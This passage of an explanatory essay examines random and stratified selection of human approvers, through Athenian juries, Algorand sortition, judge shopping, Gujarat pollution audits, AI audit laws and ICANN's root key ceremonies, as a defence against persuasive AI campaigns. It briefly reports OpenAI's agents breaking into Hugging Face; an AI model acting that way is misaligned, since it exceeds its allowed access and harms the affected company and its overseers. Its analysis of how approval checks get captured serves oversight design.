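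Correlation slightly reduces the risk of a wrongful veto, because it concentrates the compromised managers on fewer panels. If 10% of managers are compromised on average and the correlation is 0.2, the beta-binomial model gives a 23% risk when three consents are required, compared with 27% if the managers are independent.

The company could require all three managers to agree before giving an agent payment rights, but let any one of them suspend the agent. If a campaign had compromised 60 of the 100 managers, the attacker could then block a suspension 21% of the time, compared with 94% if suspensions also had to be unanimous. The company would have some needless suspensions, but these are usually easier to undo than a payment.

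## Choosing approvers by lot

Choosing the panel by lot helps as long as the members' names stay unknown, or if the panel decides before anyone can reach them. It doesn't help if a campaign has already won over the whole pool.

Suppose a company wants to draw three of its 100 managers by lot to decide on a payment. It has to settle who is on the list and whether those drawn may decline. It needs a source of randomness that no insider controls, and a way for others to check the result. It also must choose when to tell the three, when anyone else may learn their names, and how long they have to decide.

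Letting people check that a draw was fair can conflict with keeping the approvers' names secret. If the company publishes a numbered list of managers on Monday and uses Tuesday's national lottery result to pick three, anyone can check the draw and also see who was chosen. If the head of security draws the names in private, they may stay secret, but everyone else has to trust that the draw was fair.

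### How Athens drew its juries

The courts of ancient Athens drew jurors in public and had them decide the same day. According to *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* (Lanni, 2026), the city chose 6,000 potential jurors by lot each year, probably from male citizens over 30 who had volunteered. The courts sat on roughly 200 days a year and needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors each day. Private cases typically had 201 jurors and public cases 501.

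In the fifth century BC, Athenian jurors queued at the courts and officials seated them in order of arrival. In *The Athenian Constitution*, Aristotle, or possibly one of his pupils, names Anytus, a general prosecuted over the loss of Pylos, as the first person to bribe a jury. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, a reconstruction that relies partly on jokes in Athenian comedies, argues that people could identify groups of jurors and predict which courts they would sit in, which invited corruption. It suggests that some jurors later carried several identity tickets to improve their chances of getting into a court where someone was offering bribes.

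By about 330 BC, Athens had a much more elaborate procedure. The city divided its citizens into ten tribes, and each tribe's jurors arrived at a separate entrance. Before the draw, each juror put a wooden ticket with his name on it into one of his tribe's ten chests.

| Step | What happened | What it made harder |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ticket-hangers | A magistrate drew one ticket from each chest, and its owner hung up the others from that chest | Bribing a permanent official to arrange the tickets |
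| Choosing the jurors | Black and white dice decided which tickets won a seat | Bribing a few jurors the day before |
| Assigning jurors to courts | Each juror drew a counter with a court's letter on it | Packing one court with bribed jurors |
| Handing out coloured staffs | Each juror carried a staff in the colour of his court | A bribed juror slipping into another court |
| Assigning magistrates | Once the courts were full, a further draw decided who presided over each | A deal with the magistrate before the trial |
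| Choosing the timekeeper and vote counters | The magistrate drew five of the jurors by lot | Bribing whoever would time the speeches or count the votes |
| Voting in secret | Each juror dropped one of two metal balls into the urn that counted, hiding which one with his hand | Checking that a bribed juror had voted as promised |

Aristotle explains most of these steps as precautions against tampering. The purposes given here for the dice and the secret vote are inferred from how they worked.

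The dice went into a *kleroterion*, a stone slab with slots for the tickets. The slots formed five columns, so each die determined whether a row of five men would serve. If a slab held 50 full rows and the officials needed 100 jurors from it, they used 20 white dice and 30 black ones.

The large juries added a lot of protection. If a briber had bought 2,400 of the 6,000 potential jurors, and these men were as likely as anyone else to serve, the chance of a bribed majority on a jury of 501 would be about one in a million. A briber who waited until after the draw would know which jurors to approach, but would have only hours to win over about 250 people in a public place. Athenians left no count of bribed juries, so we cannot know how much bribery the procedure prevented.

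### A secret draw that others can check

*Algorand* (Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, 2017) describes a blockchain whose participants find out privately whether they have been chosen for a committee, a method called cryptographic sortition.

Each participant has a secret key, which is a long number nobody else knows, and a matching public key that everyone can see. For each draw, a participant's computer combines the secret key with public information from the blockchain to produce a number that looks random. A participant whose number falls below a cutoff joins the committee. The calculation also produces a short proof, which others can check using the public key without learning the secret one. The same inputs always give the same number, so someone who was not chosen cannot get a different number by running the calculation again.

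Committee members reveal their proofs of selection only when they vote, so nobody else can identify them beforehand. An attacker who then learns a member's name is too late to influence the vote, because each member votes only once and the system draws a new committee for the next step. In tests that simulated up to 500,000 users, the process confirmed transactions in under a minute.

A company could copy much of this. Software on each manager's phone could privately notify those chosen, each approval could carry a proof, and each panel could serve only once. But small panels and human approvers would both create problems.

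When each participant draws separately, the size of the panel varies. If each of the 100 managers has a 3% chance of being chosen, the average panel has three members, but 42% of panels have fewer than three. Raising each manager's chance to 8% reduces that share to about 1%, but the average panel then has eight members. If any three of them can approve a payment, an attacker is more likely to find three who are compromised. With 10 compromised managers in the pool, the risk is about 4%, compared with 0.07% for a panel of exactly three who must all consent.

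The company could instead let any chosen manager block the payment by showing a proof, so one uncompromised manager would be enough to stop it. Feng, Mai and Tang (2023) use a similar principle in *Scalable and Adaptively Secure Any-Trust Distributed Key Generation and All-hands Checkpointing* to create a shared cryptographic key. Their method needs a group of about 38, as long as fewer than half of all participants are corrupt, while they estimate that an earlier committee-based method would need about 6,000. But a chosen manager who was on holiday or missed the notification would count as having no objection, and nobody would know whom to remind.

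Managers also take longer than computers to read a file. A manager who needs an afternoon may be seen opening it or may ask a colleague about it. Replacing her after one vote adds work, because her successor has to read the same file.

Private notification also doesn't stop managers from selling their votes, because a chosen manager could show a briber the same proof of selection that he or she shows the company. An attacker could offer money to all 100 managers without knowing who was chosen, then pay anyone who proves that he or she was chosen and approves the request. An Athenian-style secret ballot would make this offer riskier for the attacker, who couldn't confirm how anyone voted, but companies usually want a record of who approved what.

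### Which decisions suit people chosen by lot

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political scientist Samuel Bagg argues that citizens chosen by lot are better suited to checking particular decisions than to making laws. He is concerned about capture, where wealthy or powerful people turn public decisions to their own advantage.

Bagg thinks random selection makes capture harder in three ways. Powerful people cannot influence who gets the job, as they can with elections and appointments. They have less to offer to ordinary citizens than to career officials, who may hope for well-paid jobs in the industries they regulate. Ordinary citizens are also less likely to share the political class's blind spots. An attacker could still try cash bribes or violent threats, but Bagg considers these much easier to police.

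A company that draws approvers from its own managers fully gets only the first of these advantages, because the managers have careers to think about and probably share many assumptions about the business. To get the other two, the company would have to include outsiders in the pool.

One objection to choosing approvers by lot is that novices depend on whoever briefs them, and Bagg accepts this objection for lawmaking. Laws affect one another and compete for the same money, so citizens would need years of training to judge them independently, and the trainers could steer the citizens' views. Shorter terms would make citizens more dependent on their briefings, while longer terms would give them time to form factions and build political careers. If citizens were divided into groups that each handled one subject, someone else would have to decide which subjects matter most.

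He proposes giving them a narrower task. A *citizen oversight jury* would meet for a few days or weeks at most, and those chosen would have to serve. It would answer a yes-or-no question with terms set in advance, such as whether the officials who approved a merger had favoured a private company at the public's expense. Opponents and defenders of the decision would each present their case. The jurors would need little training and get most of their information from people who openly took sides, rather than from a briefer who claimed to be neutral. Depending on its powers, the jury could overturn the decision or send it for further review.

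For the same reason, it is better to ask managers whether a payment matches an invoice and goes to a confirmed bank account than whether AI agents should be allowed to make payments. A persuasive attacker can make more arguments about the broader question. But someone still has to choose the narrow question, and a jury that hears two sides will be poorly informed if either side presents its case badly.

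Bagg's answer also deals mainly with steering after selection, but a juror may arrive with a settled view after months of talking to a persuasive AI system. He argues that political elites are less likely than ordinary people to change their views in response to new information, because those views are more central to their identity. That makes ordinary people better jurors when the information is sound, but also easier to mislead. This fits the flat-tax experiment, in which ordinary people changed their views more than policy professionals did. Bagg's case for oversight juries is theoretical, and he says each proposal would have to be judged on its own merits.

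*Constituency Juries* (2025) applies the idea to elected representatives. About 50 residents chosen by lot would question their representative every month and could issue a censure or trigger a recall election. Service would be compulsory and last three months. A legislature with 500 members and 25 to 100 jurors per member would have 12,500 to 50,000 jurors serving at any time. The article argues that this offers protection against lobbyists, because influencing so many jurors would be expensive. An AI system that can hold thousands of conversations at once would weaken that protection.

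### How a draw loses its protection

A small pool gives an attacker fewer people to win over. For example, Athens at first let local districts, called demes, fill some public offices by lot. Aristotle reports that the demes sold the places, so the city moved most of these draws to the much larger tribes.

A large pool can shrink if people choose whether to take part, as Athenian jurors could on any court day. Suppose a briber had bought 1,500 of the 6,000 jurors, far too few to control a jury drawn from the whole pool. If all 1,500 turned up on a day when only 1,000 others did, 60% of the men in the draw would be bribed, and almost every jury of 501 would have a bribed majority.

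Letting people refuse after the draw has a similar effect. If a fifth of a large pool is compromised, three approvers drawn at random are all compromised 0.8% of the time. Suppose half of the uncompromised people decline when chosen, because they are busy or dislike the responsibility, while the compromised ones always accept. A third of those who serve are then compromised, and the chance that all three are compromised rises to 3.7%. Bagg makes service mandatory for this sort of reason. A company could allow refusals only for stated reasons, such as illness or a personal interest in the payment, and have someone outside the panel check those reasons.

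Redraws let an insider keep trying until a convenient panel comes up. If 10 of the 100 managers are compromised and approval requires two of three consents, a single draw has a 2.6% chance of producing a panel with enough compromised managers to approve a request. An official who knows which managers are compromised and can secretly draw ten times, keeping the best result, raises that chance to 23%. To prevent this, the company can fix the list and the source of randomness before the draw and record every draw, including any it cancels.

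If the three approvers' names leak, they are as exposed as a permanent panel. If the company draws a new panel after every leak, an attacker who expects a panel to refuse can leak its names to get another one. The company might instead keep the original panel and shorten its deadline, or require consent from both the original members and their replacements.

The longer the gap between the draw and the decision, the more a leak matters. The gap was a few hours in the Athenian courts, and is under a minute in Algorand and up to three months for a constituency juror. Even an afternoon may be too long against an AI system, since the conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues typically lasted 14 minutes. A company can shorten the gap by completing the file before it draws the panel, so that the approvers can start reading at once. But if it gives them too little time to understand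 the file, they will have to rely on whoever summarises it for them.

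## Random assignment of judges, auditors and polling staff

Courts, regulators and election authorities already use random assignment, but some of their draws protect against much less than they seem to. Often the draw itself is honest, but the rules let an interested party choose which group it covers or ask for another draw after an unwelcome result.

### How US federal courts assign cases

The United States has 94 federal district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. One judge normally hears each case, so the panel has one member and the pool consists of the judges who could hear it. A federal statute lets each court divide cases among its judges by its own rules.

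In most districts those rules produce a random draw. But many districts have several divisions, each with its own courthouse, and some courts assign a case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff filed it. If only one judge sits there, the plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there, as U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) acknowledges. These divisions exist to serve rural areas where courthouses are far apart, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*.

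Lawyers call this judge shopping, and distinguish it from forum shopping, in which a plaintiff picks a friendly court but not the judge. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, compares judge shopping to a prosecutor placing jurors on a jury, and forum shopping to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a randomly selected group.

Choosing the group from which approvers are randomly drawn helps a dishonest requester, though much less than naming the approvers does. Suppose the company with 100 managers has four offices of 25, and 8 of its 10 compromised managers work in the same office. If the person requesting the payment can choose which office the three approvers are drawn from, the chance that all three are compromised is 2.4%, about 33 times the 0.07% for a draw from the whole company. A requester who can name the three managers is certain to succeed.

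In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to close the gap for the cases with the widest effects. It asked district courts to draw a judge at random from the whole district when a civil lawsuit seeks to block or compel statewide enforcement of a state law or nationwide enforcement of a federal law. The policy also covers regulations and executive orders.

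A plaintiff might avoid this by filing a modest case before a favoured judge and adding the nationwide demand later. Van Tatenhove (2024), in *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, suggests a rule that the judge should send the case back for a district-wide draw if the plaintiff adds the demand within 30 days, for example, or before the case has advanced significantly.

The policy is only a recommendation, however, and the Northern District of Texas, the court at the centre of the controversy, declined to follow it. Its judges discussed the policy on 27 March 2024 and agreed to change nothing, according to a letter from their chief judge described in Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US courts anti judge shopping guidelines*. Conservative litigants have filled the docket of Matthew Kacsmaryk, the court's only district judge in Amarillo, with challenges. Republicans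 in Congress called the policy overreach, and the judiciary later gave up its push, as Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* reports.

Daniel and Alex Klerman studied lawsuits over immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. On the limited evidence available, they conclude that the 2024 policy has not curbed shopping for courts or for judges (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping*, 2026). They found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for courts, but only conservatives shopped for judges. The Brennan Center thinks this is partly because most single-judge divisions currently have conservative judges. A Senate Republican introduced a bill on judge shopping in July 2026, but *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* (Bublé, 2026) reports that court observers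 expected it to make little difference.

The Klermans recommend drawing judges from the whole country for cases of national importance. That would stop plaintiffs from choosing either the judge or the court.

### Moving or refiling a case to get another judge

If only one court assigns judges at random, plaintiffs can file elsewhere. In 2022 Judge Alan Albright, who sat in Waco, heard 77% of patent cases in the Western District of Texas. After the court tried to spread patent cases among more judges, plaintiffs moved to another federal division in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026). Similarly, if a company chose approvers at random for bank transfers but not for card payments, people might switch to paying by card.

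Some plaintiffs in Chicago have found a way to get a new judge when they dislike the one randomly assigned to them. They are brand owners who sue many online sellers at once, listing them in an attachment called Schedule A. Fackrell (2026), in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, describes what she calls "defendant pinching". After seeing which judge is assigned, the plaintiff drops all the sellers but one and sues the others in a new case, which is randomly assigned again. Some plaintiffs repeat this until they get one of the judges they want.

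Some plaintiffs told the court that they were only adapting to judges' different views on how many sellers a single case may include. That may be true, but Fackrell points out that the practice moves claims away from sceptical judges whatever the motive. Some judges have sanctioned plaintiffs for this. More recently, plaintiffs seem to have started dropping the last seller as well, which ends the first case.

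The remedy, as with a resubmitted payment request, is to send the claim back to the judge first assigned to it. Mead notes in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* that federal courts already make exceptions to random assignment for closely related cases. The company in the example would need to recognise a refused payment resubmitted as two smaller ones.

### Whether appeals panels are random

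Federal appeals usually go to panels of three judges, and many legal researchers have assumed that the courts form these panels at random. In *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Levy and Chilton (2015) tested this assumption for all twelve regional appeals courts, known as circuits. They compared the courts' panels from September 2008 to August 2013 with panels that a computer program generated at random, and found evidence that some circuits did not form their panels randomly.

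The comparison could not show why. Levy then interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators in five circuits. Southern California Appellate News' *Are panels really random?* (2017) quotes her conclusion that strictly random selection was "a myth". She found that a random draw would have been impossible in practice in many instances. Mondaq's *How Are Appellate Panels Selected?* lists some of the reasons. Courts try to avoid giving one judge too many sittings close together and want judges to sit with a variety of colleagues. They also have to work around conflicts of interest, and may return a case to the panel that heard it before.

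The reasons for these adjustments are innocent, and a company would face most of the same problems with its managers. But whoever makes the adjustments can use them to influence the outcome. In the 1960s Elbert Tuttle, the chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, arranged panels so that each had at least two liberal judges, to make sure the court carried out the Supreme Court's rulings against racial segregation. Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections?* calls this the most famous case of its kind. Many people now approve of Tuttle's aim, but an official with a worse aim could have used the same power.

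Levy and Chilton's method can reveal this sort of habit because it uses data from many panels. It can't detect one rigged panel among hundreds of honest ones, and an attacker who wants a single irreversible approval needs to rig only one panel. To guard against that, the organisation can remove unavailable people from the list before the draw and record the reason for any later change.

### Computerised allocation in Poland

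Automating the draw removes some of this discretion, but people then have to trust whoever runs the software. In 2018, Poland introduced a national system, run by the Ministry of Justice, for assigning court cases to judges at random. The justice minister was also the prosecutor general, so the official in charge of prosecutions also ran the system that picked the judges.

The ministry refused to disclose the algorithm when ePaństwo, a Polish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for it. In 2021 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information. The ruling improved transparency, but an outsider would need more than a description of the algorithm to check a particular draw. They would also need the list of eligible judges, their weightings, and proof that nobody had chosen the random numbers to suit a case.

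### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that random assignment can make people more honest comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited each year by private firms that the plants chose and paid, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, tested a different arrangement over two years. The sample contained 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which the researchers placed 233 under the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. The rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had several parts:

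- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, chosen at random, to check the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

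The experiment does not show how much of this came from random assignment. The same 233 plants got assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements, so any one of these might have produced most of the effect. The bonus started a year later, but its contribution is also unclear, because auditors may have needed time to realise that the checks were real. To separate the effects, researchers would need more groups of plants, including one that still paid its randomly assigned auditors.

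Random assignment and central payment make it harder for a plant to reward a particular auditor, but they would do little against a campaign that convinced every auditor in Gujarat that emissions limits were pointless. A repeat measurement could catch a false reading whatever the auditor's reason for reporting it, as long as the second team measured properly. Some similar checks exist for approving a payment, such as phoning the supplier to confirm a bank account. There are fewer for deciding whether a model's weights are safe to release, because much of that decision depends on judgement.

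### Polling staff in Mexico and India

Mexico staffs its polling stations with ordinary citizens chosen by lot. Under the electoral law it adopted in 2014, the national election authority first draws a month of the year. In each small electoral area, a computer then selects 13% of registered voters, with a minimum of 50 people, from those born in that month or the next. Officials invite them to a training course. A second draw picks a letter of the alphabet, and officials go through the suitable people by surname, starting from that letter. They give the posts with more responsibility to people with more schooling.

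The law combines two random draws with some selection for competence. Its weak point is election morning, when voters in the queue can replace absent staff if the substitutes also fail to appear. A party could arrange for its supporters to be at the front of the queue.

Polling staff drawn at random from a neighbourhood also tend to share its political views. A basic Mexican polling station has a president, a secretary and two people who count votes. In a neighbourhood where 80% of people support one party, a purely random draw would give all four posts to its supporters 41% of the time. But supporting a party is very different from being willing to falsify a count for it, and rival parties can send representatives to watch.

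India mostly uses public employees as polling staff and randomises their postings in three stages. The first selects the staff, the second forms them into teams and assigns each team to a constituency, and the third assigns each team a polling station shortly before it sets out. As in the Athenian courts, this leaves a briber very little time.

### Who chooses the auditor of an AI company

An auditor usually reports on a decision without making it, but approvers may have little evidence besides the audit. If several approvers read the same audit before deciding whether to release a model, a compromised auditor could mislead all of them. None of the main American AI audit rules of 2026 assigns auditors at random.

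Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York required this at the time. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings, and that the auditor and developer may have no other financial interest in each other.

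| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, by lot | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer |
| Rule on the fee | Fixed, with a bonus for accuracy in the second year | Cannot depend on the audit's results |
| Other safeguards | Random repeat measurements | Requirements for competence, conflict-of-interest checks and publication |

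In the first two rows of the table, the Illinois law resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. The ban on results-based fees prevents an obvious form of bribery, but an auditor may still want to please the developer so that the developer hires it again next year. Illinois has safeguards that may help, and a published report might expose careless work. The audits have not begun, so nobody knows yet how well the safeguards work.

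California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports. According to a summary on CalMatters from before the bill was signed, auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal tie would impair their independence. Auditors who break these rules can be removed from the registry. Auditors could one day be drawn at random from the registry, but the law does not provide for this.

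Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, each company promises to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The government does not appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord also does not define who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest, an omission Desai (2026) criticizes in *Schellman CEO*. Her own firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter standards.

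OpenAI's first programme linked to the accord shows how much a company can control even after it has chosen the auditor. In November 2026 it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its work. In many cases OpenAI approves the assessment team's members and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A randomly chosen auditor working under these limits would still depend on the company for much of its evidence.

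Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists open questions, including who would license and pay auditors.

A regulator could copy Gujarat by collecting fees from all developers into one fund and drawing each auditor at random from a list, but the list might be very short. Even OpenAI's four assessors do different work. For example, Goodfire analyses models during training, while Apollo examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If only two or three organisations can do a particular job, a developer can cultivate all of them before the draw. The regulator could enlarge the pool by drawing individual experts instead of organisations,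 but it would then have to form a team from people who had never worked together.

Auditors who use the same tools may also make the same errors. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If every auditor on a list relied on the same model to read the evidence, a fault in that model could mislead whichever auditor the regulator drew.

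## Drawing approvers from separate institutions and countries

A *stratified draw* takes a set number of approvers from each of several pools, so that something that misleads one pool won't necessarily mislead the whole panel. This works only if the pools are subject to different influences, and many obvious differences between people have little effect on what influences them.

### Which differences between approvers matter

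Suppose the company with 100 managers chooses one manager, one employee of its bank and one partner at an outside accounting firm as its three approvers, instead of three managers. No single boss can dismiss all three, and a rumour in the company's offices probably won't reach the bank. The banker also answers to a regulator and the accountant to a professional body, so each has a reason to look for something different in the file.

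Choosing approvers from separate employers helps less against a message that reaches them outside work, for example through a business newspaper they all read. A shared profession is also a weakness, because an argument that exploits a gap in accountants' training could work on accountants at any firm. Mixing professions improves the chance that someone notices the gap, though the others may defer to the accountant.

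Drawing approvers from different countries helps most when the attacker is a government, since a government can more easily threaten or give orders to people within its own borders. It helps less against persuasion, because an engineer in Chile and one in Sweden may read the same mailing list. Varying approvers' age or sex looks even less useful, since the AI systems in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues out-persuaded humans in nearly every group.

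A panel is better protected when its approvers have separate exposure, meaning that an influence on one does not also reach the others. Differences in nationality, age and employer are easy to see but don't guarantee this. A company can test for it roughly by sending each pool of approvers the same mock requests, some with planted faults. If each pool wrongly passes 10% of the faulty requests and their errors are unrelated, about 1% will get past both pools in any pair. If 6% get past both, the pools' errors are related, though perhaps only because some faults are harder to spot, so the company should compare faults of similar difficulty. Even a good result can't predict how the pools would respond to a future campaign.

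### One approver from each pool, or three from a mixed pool

An attacker might have compromised 30% of one very large pool of approvers and nobody in two other pools of the same size. If the company draws one approver from each pool and all three must consent, the attacker can't succeed, because two of the approvers are always uncompromised. If the company merges the pools, 10% of the merged pool is compromised, and three approvers drawn from it are all compromised 0.1% of the time.

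The table compares the two methods for other patterns of compromise.

| Compromised share of the three pools | One from each, 3 of 3 must consent | Mixed pool, 3 of 3 | One from each, 2 of 3 must consent | Mixed pool, 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 60%, 60%, 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 36% | 35% |
| 100%, 100%, 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 22% | 22% | 65% | 65% |

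When all three approvers must consent, the stratified draw is never riskier than the mixed pool. If the compromised shares are a, b and c, the stratified draw's risk is a × b × c and the mixed pool's is ((a + b + c) / 3)³. The two risks are equal only when the three shares are equal.

Under two-of-three approval, a stratified draw, which takes one approver from each pool, can be riskier than a draw from the mixed pool. If an attacker has wholly captured two pools, the stratified draw always gives the attacker two seats, whereas the mixed draw sometimes picks two or three people from the third pool. If two pools have the same compromised share, p, and the third has none, the stratified risk is p² and the mixed risk is (4/3)p² − (16/27)p³. The stratified draw is riskier once p passes 9/16, or about 56%. A company that takes one approver from each institution should therefore require more consents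 than the number of institutions an attacker could plausibly capture.

Stratifying achieves nothing against a campaign that works equally well everywhere, as the bottom row shows. In the earlier example, where a campaign had a 5% chance of success, the risk with three required approvers was about 1.1%. If the campaign had to succeed separately in three institutions, with an independent 5% chance in each, the risk would fall to about 0.05%.

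### The key to the internet's root

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's system of names, has relied on key-holders from many countries since 2010. When someone types a web address, the Domain Name System (DNS) supplies the numerical address of the right computer. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let the user's side check that nobody has altered the answer. The signatures form a chain that starts from one key, the root key-signing key. Anyone who secretly used this key could help make forged answers look genuine.

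The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). About four times a year, people meet at one of the sites to sign the keys that will be in daily use for the next three months.

Outside volunteers, called trusted community representatives, hold some of what the ceremony needs. Each site has seven crypto officers, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a device. Another seven people hold pieces of a key for recovering the system from a backup after a disaster, which takes five of them. All of these volunteers must come from "organizationally separate parties" with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate PTI, which runs the ceremonies,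 or Verisign, which helps manage the root.

*Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010) describes a procedure in which ICANN staff and outside officers need each other. One ICANN employee opens the safe that contains the devices, and another opens the safe that contains the officers' deposit boxes. Each box opens only with two keys, the officer's own and one held by the employee running the ceremony. The box contains a smart card, sealed in a tamper-evident bag, that the officer uses to help activate the device. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so the security comes from the locks, the bags and the people present.

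This is close to a stratified panel with ICANN's staff as one pool and the volunteers as another, though ICANN selects the volunteers rather than drawing them by lot. *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* (Kolkman, 2015) quotes the design target of a less than one-in-a-million chance of a successful conspiracy if 5% of participants are dishonest. Three officers alone would not meet this target, because the chance that three independent people are all dishonest is one in 8,000. For five independent people, the chance is about one in 3.2 million. But if their dishonesty had a correlation of 0.2, the beta-binomial model used earlier would put the chance for five people at about one in 950.

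IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active key-holders from 17 countries, and no two officers at the same site come from the same country. Any three who activate a device therefore come from three countries. A government that wanted to coerce them would usually have to act outside its borders, although both sites are in the United States.

The trusted community representatives come from different countries, but their exposure to persuasion is less varied. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* includes geographic and cultural diversity, but also English, an understanding of the DNS and familiarity with the bodies that run it. An argument in English in the right technical forum might reach all of them, and an attacker could also find their names online and approach them one by one. Their listed countries are only a rough guide to where they are based. Of the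 seven officers who served the Virginia site in April 2020, IANA lists two under the United States, but the minutes of an ICANN board meeting that month record that three were based there.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff went to upgrade the locks on a safe and found that it would not open. Drilling into it took about 20 hours over two days (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*), and the team worried that the officers would have to fly home before the drilling was finished. ICANN had a complete replica of the facility in Virginia, but the 2010 guide did not let an officer serve both sites, so moving the ceremony would have meant assembling a different group. The ceremony took place in California four days late.

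Two months later the pandemic stopped most of the officers from travelling. Without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July, so ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options, in order of preference:

- Hold the ceremony in Virginia as planned.
- Hold it with the three Virginia officers based in the US, with nobody to spare if one fell ill.
- Hold it in California with local staff and no officers in the room.
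- Stop signing the root, at a high risk of widespread outages.

ICANN took the third option. Four of the California site's seven officers sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area. Only seven people, all ICANN or PTI staff, were in the facility. The officers watched by video and could interrupt. The staff signed nine months of keys instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again until about February 2021.

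The ceremony took place on the planned date, but with much less separation between institutions. ICANN and PTI staff had everything they needed to activate the device, and the outsiders were now only witnesses. An internal ICANN committee had revised the rules on 6 April to allow this, and the board approved the plan ten days later. An attacker who couldn't persuade officers in several countries might have tried to persuade that committee instead.

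Davies, who ran the operation, called the dispersal of roles around the world "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such an event. In the longer term, ICANN also did not replace the root key every three years as it had planned. In July 2026 it gave the pandemic and a change of hardware as the reasons.

The officers' role was always partly to detect misuse. Kolkman, an officer at the time, explains that staff could drill open the deposit boxes and use the cards in an emergency. At each ceremony the officers check the bags and boxes for signs that this has happened. Davies says the design mainly guards against undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it discovers an intrusion. A company that releases a model's weights cannot undo the release, so outsiders who could only detect a wrongful release would offer much less protection.

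### What separate institutions still share

Suppose regulators in three countries each supply an approver for a model's release, and all three hire the same consultancy to explain the test results. If an attacker corrupts the consultancy's report 2% of the time and a corrupted report always convinces all three, the risk that every approver is compromised can't fall below 2%, however many regulators join. If each approver also has an independent 10% chance of being compromised in some other way, the chance of this happening to all three adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

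To avoid this, each institution could commission its own analysis from a different firm and name everyone who helped write it. The institutions would also need to check each firm's sources, because two consultancies may have put the same questions to the same AI supplier's model or relied on the developer's own summary. Separate analyses cost more, and qualified firms may be scarce.

A common language makes it easier for one campaign to reach several countries. Different languages used to give some protection, but an AI system that can write in many languages weakens it. Such a campaign might still reach all of those countries without persuading people in each. How much a multinational panel adds depends on whether a campaign that wins over officials in one country is more likely to succeed in the next, and neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues show whether it is.

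### The costs of approvers abroad

Secrecy and export laws may stop foreign approvers from reading the whole file. Suppose a company wants an American, a French and a Japanese approver to decide on releasing a model's weights, and the test results include details that only Americans with a security clearance may see. The other two would have to rely on a summary written by a cleared American. If the company instead chose only foreigners who could get American clearance, the American government would in effect decide who could be an approver. The approvers may also have conflicting duties, for example if one country's law requires an approver to report a danger that another country's law forbids her to disclose.

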